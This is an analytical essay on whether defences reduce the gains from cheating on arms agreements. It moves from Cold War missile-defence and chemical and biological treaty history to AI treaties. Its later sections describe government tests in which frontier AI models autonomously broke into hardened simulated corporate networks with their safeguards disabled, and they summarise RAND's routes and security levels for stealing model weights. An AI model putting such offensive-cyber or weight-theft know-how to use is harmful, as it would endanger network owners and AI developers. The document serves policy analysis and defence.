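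Mason's argument was stronger, though a rough calculation shows that whether it holds depends on what the interceptors protect. Suppose each side keeps 100 declared missiles in fixed silos, and a cheater has hidden another 100. The cheater fires one hidden missile at each of its rival's silos and holds its declared missiles in reserve. Each missile that gets through has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it targets. Each side also has 20 interceptors, each of which stops one missile.

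| What each side's interceptors protect | Victim's missiles that survive | Missiles that reach the cheater in reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no interceptors) | 20 | 20 |
| Missile silos | 36 | 36 |
| Cities | 20 | 0 |
| Cities, with the declared missiles on submarines | 100 | 80 |

Interceptors around silos preserve more of the victim's missiles and so make cheating more dangerous for the cheater. Interceptors around the cheater's cities stop all 20 of the missiles fired in reply, so the cheater escapes retaliation. Giving the victim's cities the same protection doesn't help much, because the cheater can still send 100 declared missiles against 20 interceptors. Real interceptors would miss some of their targets, and a leader might not attack if there were even a small chance of losing a city. Small defences, like small violations, matter more after deep cuts in arsenals. If each side had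 10,000 missiles, 100 hidden ones would destroy about 80 silos and leave 9,920, and 20 interceptors would make almost no difference.

The last row of the table is close to what Mason wanted. He asked why Gromyko had left out missiles on submarines, which are hard to find and therefore hard to destroy in a first strike. Tsarapkin answered that a submarine could approach unnoticed and fire all 16 of its missiles, and that nobody could keep it under constant inspection. Mason pointed out that submarines come into port, where inspectors could count the missiles. The choice was between a weapon that would survive an attack and one that inspectors could easily watch.

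None of this would have found the hidden missiles. Mason complained that Moscow would let inspectors see the declared launch pads but not search for undeclared ones. He added that the problem would be acute under Gromyko's plan but not the Western one, presumably because the West meant to keep large arsenals for longer. The Italian delegate, Francesco Cavalletti, said he was still waiting to hear whether the Soviet Union would open its declared missile factories to inspection, and how anyone would find hidden missiles in the first stage, before full inspection was possible.

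The West also had self-interested reasons to refuse. In December 1962 the American delegate had objected that equal numbers of missiles would end the West's lead in quantity and eliminate its bombers and nuclear-armed submarines, where it was well ahead. The Soviet side had grounds for suspicion too. By the Romanian delegate's figures, the United States had just over 500 long-range missiles in early 1964 and planned to have about 1,200 in 1965. The first stage of the American plan, a 30 percent cut, would reduce 1,200 missiles to 840, which was still more than the United States had in early 1964.

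By September 1964 the delegates had not agreed on how to study the umbrella proposal. The Soviet Union wanted the committee to accept the principle before a working group took up the details. The Western powers refused, and nobody ever tried the proposal.

### A treaty against defences

The American delegate, William Foster, had already suggested in January 1964 that a freeze on missiles should cover interceptors as well. The Soviet Union accepted much the same reasoning in May 1972, when its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and President Richard Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The treaty banned nationwide defences and the development, testing and deployment of interceptor systems based at sea, in the air or in space.

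The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was meant to keep both the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable. If neither could block a retaliatory strike, neither could gain by striking first, and neither needed more missiles to overcome the other's defences. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev recounted the treaty's history to Ronald Reagan, saying that responsible leaders had concluded after years of discussion that a working defence was impossible and that trying to build one would only fuel the arms race (State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation*, 1986, second morning).

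The political scientist Robert Jervis provided the theory in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that states cooperate more readily when they gain less by cheating and lose less when others cheat, and that both are more likely when defending is easier than attacking. If defensive weapons also look different from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and a neighbour that starts buying offensive weapons reveals its intentions. When defence has the advantage and is easy to recognise, a state that keeps an agreement can safely wait to see whether others are keeping it.

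Nuclear weapons complicate this, because the threat of retaliation is what protects a country. A submarine missile that survives an attack serves as a defence, although it can kill millions of people. A shield over cities has an offensive effect, because it frees its owner to attack. Jervis noted that, for this reason, some supporters of arms control opposed interceptors around cities but approved of them around missile fields. The Soviet Union put its one permitted interceptor site around Moscow. The United States put its site beside missile silos in North Dakota and closed it in 1976, within months of it becoming fully operational.

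The ABM Treaty was also fairly easy to monitor. A national missile defence needs enormous radars, which take years to build and can be seen by satellites. American intelligence found one in 1983 near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The radar had not given the Soviet Union a working national missile defence in the meantime.

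But the treaty depended on the large arsenals it left in place. With thousands of missiles on each side, a few hidden ones made no difference. In a world without nuclear missiles, which Reagan said he wanted, the treaty would have offered no protection against a cheater.

### Reykjavik

In 1983 Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defences, including weapons in space. He and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, and American notetakers paraphrased what they said.

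The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records Gorbachev's opening offer. The two countries would halve their long-range nuclear forces, remove their medium-range missiles from Europe, promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for at least ten years, and test space weapons only in laboratories. Reagan wanted a new treaty that would take precedence over the ABM Treaty. Under it, either country could test defences beyond the old limits if it invited the other's representatives to watch. If the defences worked, the country that had them would have to share them, and the two governments would have two years to negotiate the sharing and the elimination of ballistic missiles.

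Reagan gave several reasons for wanting a missile shield even after the missiles were eliminated. On the first morning he said that nobody could guarantee that "a madman like Hitler" would not build nuclear weapons. That afternoon, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said that defences would also protect both countries against cheating and against the missiles of third countries. The next day he compared them to gas masks. He recalled that governments had outlawed poison gas after the First World War but people had kept their masks, and said this was a good thing because the gas came back. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985) records that he had used a version of this comparison at the Geneva summit the year before.

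Gorbachev had several objections. At Geneva he had said that the United States might think a shield would let it strike first, and that weapons built to hit missiles in space might also hit targets on earth. Reagan replied to the first objection that the missiles would be gone before anyone deployed a shield. The second objection was weaker. Gorbachev's interpreter later called it ill-informed, and remembered hearing the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov say at Reykjavik that such attacks would be extremely difficult and not worth the cost.

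Gorbachev didn't believe the promise to share either. He said the United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories, so it would not hand over its most advanced weapons technology. Reagan replied that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not get the benefits. He may well have meant it, but his second term ended in January 1989, so his successors would have had to keep the promise.

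The summit ended over an objection about timing. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that afternoon records the last session, in which the two sides compared draft texts that looked very similar. Both would have halved long-range nuclear forces by the end of 1991. By the end of 1996, the American text would have eliminated all ballistic missiles, while the Soviet text would have eliminated all long-range nuclear arms, including bombers. Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and the American secretary of state, George Shultz, said, "Let's do it."

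Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on what SDI researchers might do during those ten years. The American draft allowed whatever research, development and testing the ABM Treaty permitted, but the two governments interpreted the treaty differently. Gorbachev wanted space-based parts tested only in laboratories. Reagan said that scientists eventually have to go outdoors to try out what they have made, and complained that the whole agreement was failing over one word. Gorbachev said it was a matter of principle, and that if he let the United States prepare a shield while he gave up his missiles, people at home would call him a fool. The meeting ended without an agreement. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), a Soviet record, gives Reagan's last offer in almost the same words as the American record.

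Each leader was right about a different stage of disarmament. Once every missile is gone, a shield over cities no longer protects an attacker from retaliation, because the victim has no missiles ready to fire. If a cheater has hidden 100 missiles and its victim has 100 good interceptors, the hidden missiles are worth very little. Reagan's shield would therefore have been most useful after abolition. But while each side still had perhaps a few hundred missiles, the same shield could have blocked whatever retaliation the other side could still launch after a first strike. Reagan's schedule put deployment after abolition, but a country that had spent ten years testing might have been able to deploy early. The ban on outdoor tests was meant to prevent such early deployment.

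Even after all missiles had been eliminated, a shield that only one country owned would have been dangerous. Its owner could have rebuilt its missiles first and then shot down the first few that its rival rebuilt. Reagan's argument therefore depended on his promise to share the shield.

Gorbachev offered a weaker form of insurance. He said laboratory work, including mock-ups, could continue for the whole ten years, and this would guard against the nuclear madman Reagan feared. Both countries would then have known how to build a shield without having one. Reagan rejected this, asking why the world should live under the threat for another ten years. But Reagan's own proposal would not have produced a deployed shield during those ten years either.

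The two governments later made large cuts without settling the argument. In 1987 they signed a treaty abolishing medium-range missiles, and in 1991 they signed one reducing long-range forces. The ABM Treaty was still in force at the time, and SDI had deployed nothing. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and the next day Russia renounced START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. START II had never come into force and Russia had other complaints about it, so the episode is only weak evidence that defences destroy agreements.

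### Would a shared shield have lasted?

Even if Reagan had kept his promise and both countries had built excellent shields, the result might have been worse than mutual vulnerability, as the political scientist Charles Glaser had explained two years before the summit in *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984). When both countries have thousands of missiles that can survive an attack, neither can change the situation much by building a few hundred more or making them more accurate. But when both have perfect shields, a country that learns how to get even a few warheads through can destroy several of its rival's cities while its own remain safe. Each country would therefore worry constantly about what the other's engineers were working on. Both would have strong reasons to keep improving their missiles and shields, and an agreement to stop would be hard to maintain because a small amount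 of cheating could bring a large advantage.

A small secret change can matter a great deal when a shield has made missiles useless, just as it can when they have been scrapped in deep cuts.

Glaser was mainly discussing shields in a world where countries still had missiles. Reagan's plan combined a shield with a ban, which should be sturdier than either alone because a cheater would have to build missiles in secret and also find a way through the shield. It would have to find that way without test flights, or risk someone seeing them. But research on decoys and other ways of fooling interceptors might look like ordinary work to improve the shield, since its designers need to know what could defeat it. A country might then come close to a breach without doing anything an inspector could clearly call a violation.

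Glaser also warned that removing the fear of nuclear war could make conventional war more likely. The Soviet bloc had larger conventional forces in Europe than NATO. Reagan accepted at Reykjavik that the United States and the Soviet Union would have to deal with conventional weapons too, but neither draft in the final session mentioned them.

### Gas masks and germ laboratories

Reagan compared his proposed shield to gas masks, which are among the few defences that armies have kept alongside a ban for a century. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession, and many countries reserved the right to reply in kind. So the masks of the 1930s accompanied large stocks of gas, whereas Reagan wanted a shield for a world in which the weapons it was meant to stop had been eliminated.

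Masks reduced the value of gas. Chlorine caused panic at Ypres in 1915, when soldiers had no protection, but armies soon issued masks and the same attack achieved much less. The Germans responded in July 1917 by introducing mustard gas, which burns the skin, so a mask alone was not enough. Full protective suits came later, but they are hot and clumsy, and soldiers tire quickly in them. An attacker can therefore gain something just by forcing the other side to put on suits, though the attacker's own troops may have to wear them too.

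The main armies of the Second World War had both gas and masks, but did not use gas against each other on the battlefields of Europe. Britain alone had handed out some 38 million masks to civilians by the time the war began. Besides the masks, the threat of retaliation discouraged the use of gas. President Franklin Roosevelt promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first but would retaliate if an enemy did, and Hitler's advisers wrongly believed that the Allies also had nerve agents. Many officers also disliked gas because it depended on the wind and slowed their own advance.

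The later uses of gas don't help us choose between these explanations. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. In each case the victims had poor protection at first and little or no ability to retaliate with gas. We can say only that masks made gas less useful, and that a weapon of doubtful value is easier to give up.

Gas masks, like Mason's interceptors, could in principle protect an attacker, since troops wearing them can release gas and then advance through it. This has not made masks a threat to treaties, probably because they are cheap and almost every army has them.

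The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans possession of chemical weapons and includes rules meant to make defences against them acceptable. Every member has the right to develop protective equipment and to receive help if threatened with such weapons, but must report on its protective programmes every year. Members may make small, declared amounts of the most dangerous chemicals to test their equipment. No member may hold more than one tonne of these chemicals in total for all permitted purposes, which is too little to fight a war, and inspectors visit the facilities that make them.

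Protection for soldiers does little for anyone else, though. Syria joined the convention in 2013. A joint inquiry by the United Nations and the convention's inspectorate found that the Syrian air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The victims were mostly civilians without masks. A defence lowers the reward for cheating only if it protects the people the cheater would attack.

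Defences are harder to use as insurance against cheating on biological weapons, because research on defence can resemble a breach. A laboratory needs anthrax to test an anthrax vaccine, and to prepare for new weapons it may need to make something that a weapon designer would also make. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 therefore allows members to keep germs and toxins in types and quantities that have a protective or other peaceful purpose. The convention has no inspectors, and outsiders cannot easily tell what a laboratory's purpose is.

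The Soviet Union exploited this by building an enormous secret weapons programme after it joined the convention, much of it behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, but in September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon was also planning to produce an altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it. Officials called these projects defensive. Some arms control experts thought the bomblet broke the convention, which has no exception for building delivery devices.

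Even an honest defensive programme could damage an agreement in this way. In a trust dilemma, a state that sees a rival making dangerous germs in secret may conclude that the rival is cheating and start a programme of its own. Since 1991 members of the convention have agreed to send each other yearly descriptions of their biodefence programmes, but many don't, and nobody checks the descriptions that are sent. A vaccine can also protect an attacker from its own weapon, so a state that secretly vaccinates its troops against an unusual disease would give its neighbours good reason to worry.

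### Conditions for a useful defence

If Gromyko's plan had kept its missiles on submarines and allowed interceptors only around silos, the defences would have made a hidden arsenal less useful without protecting its owner from retaliation. Reagan's shield would have had a similar effect after abolition if both countries had received it at about the same time. Before abolition, it could have endangered the agreement it was supposed to insure. Negotiators therefore have to ask not only whether a device is defensive, but also how the victim of a breach would respond and whether the cheater could use the same device to block that response.

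They also need a way to tell a defence from a breach. An interceptor site beside a missile field is easy to recognise, and inspectors can check a one-tonne limit on nerve agent, but the purpose of an experiment in a closed laboratory is much harder to verify. If the defence requires making the forbidden weapon, it should probably stay small and open to foreign inspectors, even if that makes it less effective.

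The final condition is that the defence must be good enough to stop the cheater from profiting. If a shield stops 80 of 100 hidden missiles, the other 20 can still destroy 20 cities, and the threat to use them may be almost as powerful as before. But if masks and suits protect 80 percent of an army from gas, the attack has probably failed. An imperfect defence is therefore most useful when the cheater needs a large effect to profit from breaking the treaty. When one success would be enough, the defence must be nearly perfect, and then it has the weakness that Glaser described.

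## Can defences limit what a cheater gains from a stronger AI?

A gas mask or an interceptor protects against one kind of weapon, but a state that secretly trains a more capable AI could use it in many ways. It might break into its rival's computers, design new weapons, improve its existing forces or get richer. At the extreme, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could challenge it. Each gain requires a different defence. The defences don't have to be perfect, since even a modest one made cheating easier to deter in the worked model.

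### What the newest models can break into

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests how well advanced AI models can attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, on a network called The Last Ones. Taking over this network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had succeeded, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in six of ten. But the network was weakly protected, nobody was monitoring it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms.

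AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, and published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows systems for offices, administrators and researchers. AISI signed or encrypted the internal traffic, gave administrators a dedicated workstation, and installed software that blocks suspicious programs. It also left out the planted route that The Last Ones had contained. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without login details, and had to recover a scrambled form of the password for the research system's main administrator account. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the models received no guidance beyond this goal.

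Two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while an older one never succeeded. The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
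| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both successful models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier networks.

Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The network had no human or AI security team to respond to an intruder. A Windows feature that protects passwords was off because it clashed with the simulation software. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they reached protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines.

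Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could already compromise some British company networks on their own.

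### Can defenders hold off a model a generation ahead?

Stronger AI helps defenders too, and the balance between attack and defence can shift as both sides invest more. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) found that in cybersecurity, extra investment tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high.

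Suppose, for example, that a program has ten serious flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them separately, and each has the same chance of finding any given flaw. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed.

| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
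| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

When both sides put in little effort, the attacker rarely finds a flaw. With moderate effort, the attacker finds about half the flaws, and the defender has missed half of those. With enough effort, the defender fixes nearly every flaw before the attacker can use it.

A better attacker makes little difference in this example. If the defender finds 90 percent of the flaws, improving the attacker's rate from 90 to 99 percent raises the chance of a break-in only from 61 to 65 percent. But this assumes that, with enough luck, either side could find any given flaw. If there is even one flaw that the defender's model cannot recognise, the stronger attacker gets in at least 99 percent of the time.

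The Zero Energy results look more like the second case, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its successors always succeeded. A defender with the older model still has some hope, because it knows how its own network is laid out and can stop an intruder by blocking any one step the attack depends on. GPT-5.6 Sol might therefore find enough of the weaknesses that GPT-6 Astra exploited. AISI's runs did not test this, because nobody was defending the network. They also don't show how much of the improvement came from extra training compute, which is what a treaty would limit.

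Complying defenders would have far more chips than a cheater. By Epoch AI's count, the world has about two thousand times as many frontier AI chips as a hidden cluster of 10,000. Even a small fraction of the declared chips could run permitted models over every important program repeatedly. Defenders would also have more time. Now, a better model arrives before they have fixed everything the last one could find. If the agreement stopped the best legal model from improving, they could keep working until it found nothing new. They would still be vulnerable through flaws that only the cheater's model can find.

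Defenders can also put several barriers in an intruder's way. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that if attackers speed up relative to detection, the number of barriers has to grow in proportion. Suppose an intruder has an even chance of getting past each of ten barriers undetected, so it gets past all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If a faster model raises the chance at each barrier to 80 percent, the intruder succeeds about once in nine attempts, and the defender needs about 31 barriers to restore the original odds.

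Defenders may find it cheaper to slow the intruder down by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting how fast data leaves the network, and locking accounts that show unusual activity. The arithmetic also holds only if the barriers fail independently, but in Zero Energy, one mistake in the router let the models bypass the outer machines.

In the model of *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an attacker gains from AI partly by eroding the defender's AI, so a defender that relies more on AI has more to lose. A defender that starts with the advantage can lose it as it invests more. This effect works against the more hopeful one that Garfinkel and Dafoe found. Which one dominates probably depends on whether the defender spends its money on fixing flaws permanently or on AI guards that an attacker can learn to fool.

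AI companies already try to give defenders a head start. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of defensive partners under Project Glasswing, according to Airbus Protect (2026). OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of its model and that the public version has tighter safeguards. It also said that it vets anyone who wants wider access for cyber work (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*).

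The head start is short. Haigh cited reporting by AISI that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are four to six months behind the frontier. He therefore expects open models comparable in ability to Astra during 2027. Once such a model is released, its developer cannot recall it or force users to keep its safeguards. Four to six months is ample time to install patches, which the NCSC wants done within hours, but hardly enough to replace old systems throughout a large organisation.

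Defenders would get no head start from a secret breakout, because the cheater would not share its model with them. They might first learn what it can do from an attack. The open-model lag is also a poor guide to how long the cheater's lead would last. Followers catch up quickly today because they can train larger models, which complying states would have promised not to do.

Many organisations would not use the time well in any case. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that only those that invest heavily get the benefit of doing so. In the NCSC's latest annual report, 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began by one of four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts (ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*). In November 2026 an AI-assisted attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions,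 and five days later millions of benefit claimants still could not use many of its online services.

Since some attacks will get through, defenders also need to limit the harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) calls for measures that avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy its effects, because controlling who has a capability gets harder as more developers acquire it. An electricity company, for example, could keep its control systems off the internet, watch for intruders, and practise restarting the grid by hand, all without knowing which model would attack it.

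But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that work on defensive AI may speed up offensive AI too. A tool that finds flaws in a state's own software can also find them in its rival's, so a large defensive programme may look like preparation for an attack, as defensive research on germs does. A cheater could also use its stronger model to fix flaws in its own networks and so escape retaliatory cyberattacks.

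A well-prepared country could probably prevent a cheater from disrupting its whole economy for months, because the cheater would have to succeed in many places and stay there. The country has much less chance of protecting any particular secret, because the cheater needs to get in only once.

### New weapons and better armies

Defence against biological weapons looks harder still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction system, which might still not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a somewhat weaker system. In that case, complying states would be vulnerable even if the cheater's model were no better than theirs.

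The safest investments are therefore defences that work without identifying the pathogen beforehand, such as respirators and better air filters. Sewage monitoring could detect an outbreak early. These measures would save lives but would not fully protect a country. A state also has reasons not to use such a weapon, because an infectious disease can spread back across its border and the victim may find out who released it. A secret vaccine would remove the first reason.

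AI could also make ordinary forces stronger, by improving their drones and missiles or helping commanders plan faster. The defences against this are mostly old ones, such as dispersing aircraft, protecting bases and keeping allies. Defenders have time to respond if the cheater has to build new hardware, because factories and test ranges take time to set up and are often visible to satellites. Better software for weapons already in service could arrive overnight, and satellites would not detect it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found that military technologies vary greatly, with missiles among those likely to favour the attacker. A general increase in defence spending might therefore do little against the weapon a cheater chooses.

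### Why nuclear retaliation might cap an AI lead

A decisive strategic advantage would make all these smaller gains permanent. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define this strictly, as a state's ability to secure the outcomes it wants across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt AI will make this possible, partly because the state would first have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level.

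The defence against such an advantage is an assured second strike, meaning nuclear forces that could survive an attack and still destroy much of the attacker's country. A cheater that won every cyber contest might still be unable to dictate terms to a rival with missile submarines at sea. Moderately better submarine detection would not be enough to change this. If the rival had eight submarines on patrol and the cheater had to find each one separately, it would need a 98.7 percent chance of finding each to have a 90 percent chance of finding all eight. Even then, it would run a one-in-ten risk of nuclear retaliation.

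A breakthrough that exposed every submarine at once would change this, because the eight searches would no longer be independent. A cyber attack that stopped the order to fire from reaching any submarine would change it too. A missile shield could then stop the few missiles that were still launched. States can guard against these dangers by keeping several kinds of nuclear force and several separate ways of sending orders, and by leaving AI and network connections out of the most critical links. These precautions are worth taking even without a treaty.

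The threat of a second strike also protects against only the worst outcomes. No government would plausibly start a nuclear war over stolen designs or lost export markets, so a cheater could still make large gains if it stayed well short of threatening its rival's survival. States without nuclear weapons would have to rely on a nuclear-armed ally, which might hesitate to retaliate on their behalf.

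### The temptation to strike first

A state that expects to end up at a rival's mercy may prefer to fight while it still can, which political scientists call preventive war. The rival may promise to behave well, but it will have little reason to keep its promise once it is overwhelmingly strong. The two states may therefore fight because neither can make a binding promise, even though both would be better off with one.

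Patell and Guest model this as a game in which the weaker state must choose before it knows the stronger state's intentions. War would harm the weaker state, but it would be even worse off if the stronger state destroyed its independence, which they call trampling. Suppose the weaker state loses 20 from war and 100 from trampling. It should then attack if it thinks the chance of trampling is above 20 percent.

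Three doubts may keep the weaker state from attacking: a decisive advantage may be impossible, the rival may not be about to get one, or the rival may not want to use it for trampling. If the weaker state thinks each doubt has a 50 percent chance of being wrong, given that the earlier ones are wrong, the overall risk is 12.5 percent and it should wait. At 60 percent, the risk is about 22 percent and it should attack. Assurances therefore do not have to remove all fear, but a fairly small change in opinion could start a war.

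If survivable forces reduce the harm the rival can do from 100 to 40 in the same calculation, the weaker state should attack only if it thinks the risk is above 50 percent. A government that discovered a breach late would then have less reason to bomb the data centres immediately.

Patell and Guest also consider what the stronger state could do to reassure its rival, taking the United States as their example. Spending money to prove peaceful intentions doesn't work, because an aggressive government would spend it too. An aggressive government has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a peaceful one does, since it plans to dominate its rival later. A penalty for breaking a promise can work only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination, and public embarrassment is unlikely to be that large. Intentions can also change, because a new leader takes office or because having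 great power changes the current one.

One of their more promising ideas is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control. The United States could use the chips remotely as long as it kept its word, and the host could seize or destroy them if it did not. A treaty might require this of both parties, so that a cheater would risk losing its legal computing power. But the cheater might try to recover the chips by force, or might have become so powerful that it no longer needed them.

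Another idea is an active shield, a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked, so its owner could not use it for a first strike. Rivals would need proof that nobody had tampered with it, that it made up enough of the owner's arsenal, and that neither side could fool its sensors. A weapon that switches off outside a set area would be easier to trust, because it only has to detect its own location.

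Less ambitious measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and requiring the American president to consult Congress before a first strike. Patell and Guest expect no single measure to be enough, but they think several together might be, especially if the rival is already unsure of the danger.

They mainly address a lead that everyone can see. A government cannot easily promise restraint in using a secret programme while denying that it has one. Both parties could give their assurances when they sign the treaty, before either has cheated, but a promise not to build certain systems still requires proof that no hidden ones exist, which brings back the problem of undeclared chips. Assurances would help most after inspectors found a breach, because they would give the victim a reason to negotiate before attacking.

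### Economic gains

Defences hardly affect the economic gains from a stronger model. A cheater might use it to discover drugs, design better chips or run companies more efficiently, and none of these uses involves an attack that a rival could block. Some would benefit other countries through cheaper goods and new medicines. But growth could pay for a larger army later, and better chips could extend the cheater's lead in AI.

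The need for secrecy limits these gains a little. A state that suddenly sold products well beyond its known abilities would invite questions about how it had made them, although it might pass off a steady flow of discoveries as ordinary research. If the breach was discovered, trade sanctions could reduce the gains further. The treaty could also share the benefits of permitted AI, as in Stafford and Trager's pact, so that a state had less to gain by developing stronger AI on its own.

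Whether damage limitation is enough could depend on how much of the gain is economic. Suppose half of what the two states are competing for is economic, and defences halve the rest. The cheater then keeps 75 percent of the gain, just below the 78 percent at which cheating stopped being worthwhile in the worked model. If the economic part is 60 percent, the cheater keeps 80 percent and cheating is still worthwhile. Nobody knows the real proportions, and they may differ between the two governments.

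### Defending against a capability nobody has seen

All these judgements rest on what current models can do, but a cheater would use one that its victims had never been able to study. AISI's experience shows that even experts can underestimate the next model. It had access to the most advanced systems and had tracked their cyber abilities since 2023, yet it predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A model then solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI also called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)). A government that felt safe because its defences had passed every available test might also be underestimating the next model.

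One reply is that some defences depend less on outthinking the attacker. A backup in a locked vault is safe from a purely remote attack, however clever the model is, and an air filter traps germs without having to identify them. These defences can still fail, for example if an attacker bribes or deceives the person with the key, but as AI improves they should lose their value more slowly than software designed to detect malicious behaviour.

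Governments could also practise at a disadvantage by having last year's model defend a network against this year's. The result would give a rough idea of how much protection survives a gap of one generation, but it would not reliably predict how much survives a gap of three. Testing against a model above the treaty's compute limit would require someone to train one, which the treaty forbids. Both parties might accept a single supervised test model, but it would carry the dangers the treaty exists to prevent and would be a tempting target for theft.

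The cheater also can't be sure an attack will work. It can rehearse against a copy of its rival's network, but the copy may be inaccurate, and it can't rehearse a real attack on nuclear submarines without risking war. Even a small doubt may deter it from a strike that must succeed completely the first time. Doubt is less likely to deter theft, because a failed attempt may cost only a few hundred dollars and the cheater can try again.

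## Does securing model weights and research secrets lower the gain from a breach?

A state can get around a compute limit by stealing a trained model from its rival. The theft uses no training compute, so a limit measured in FLOP does not forbid it. Under the MIRI draft, the thief would break the limit only if it then trained the stolen model further with more than 10²³ FLOP. It would also not need a large training cluster, which is the most visible part of a breach. The American research organisation RAND (2024) estimated that training GPT-4 would take a single chip thousands of years. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

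Good security would prevent theft. It would also slow a follower that trains its own model in secret, by reducing diffusion, the flow of knowledge from the leading programme. Both effects would lengthen the response window, because a cheater that has to do more of the work itself takes longer to get ahead, which gives inspectors more time to catch it. Neither effect would change T, the payoff from a successful breakout.

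### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to steal a model, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing employees and storming the building. RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the lower levels. The staffing and budgets below come from RAND's definitions, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study.

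| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Access controls, multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, encryption in transit, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Strict control of access, software that hinders copying, two independent layers of defence |
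| SL4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and the backing of a state | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of the weights while the model runs, four layers |
| SL5 | A thousand specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and state-level infrastructure | Storage with no outside network connection, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

A treaty between the United States and China would need security close to SL5. The most capable states can mount more than 100 operations a year of the size that SL4 should stop, and they would surely give stealing a rival's best model higher priority than any of those. Even SL5 describes only a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

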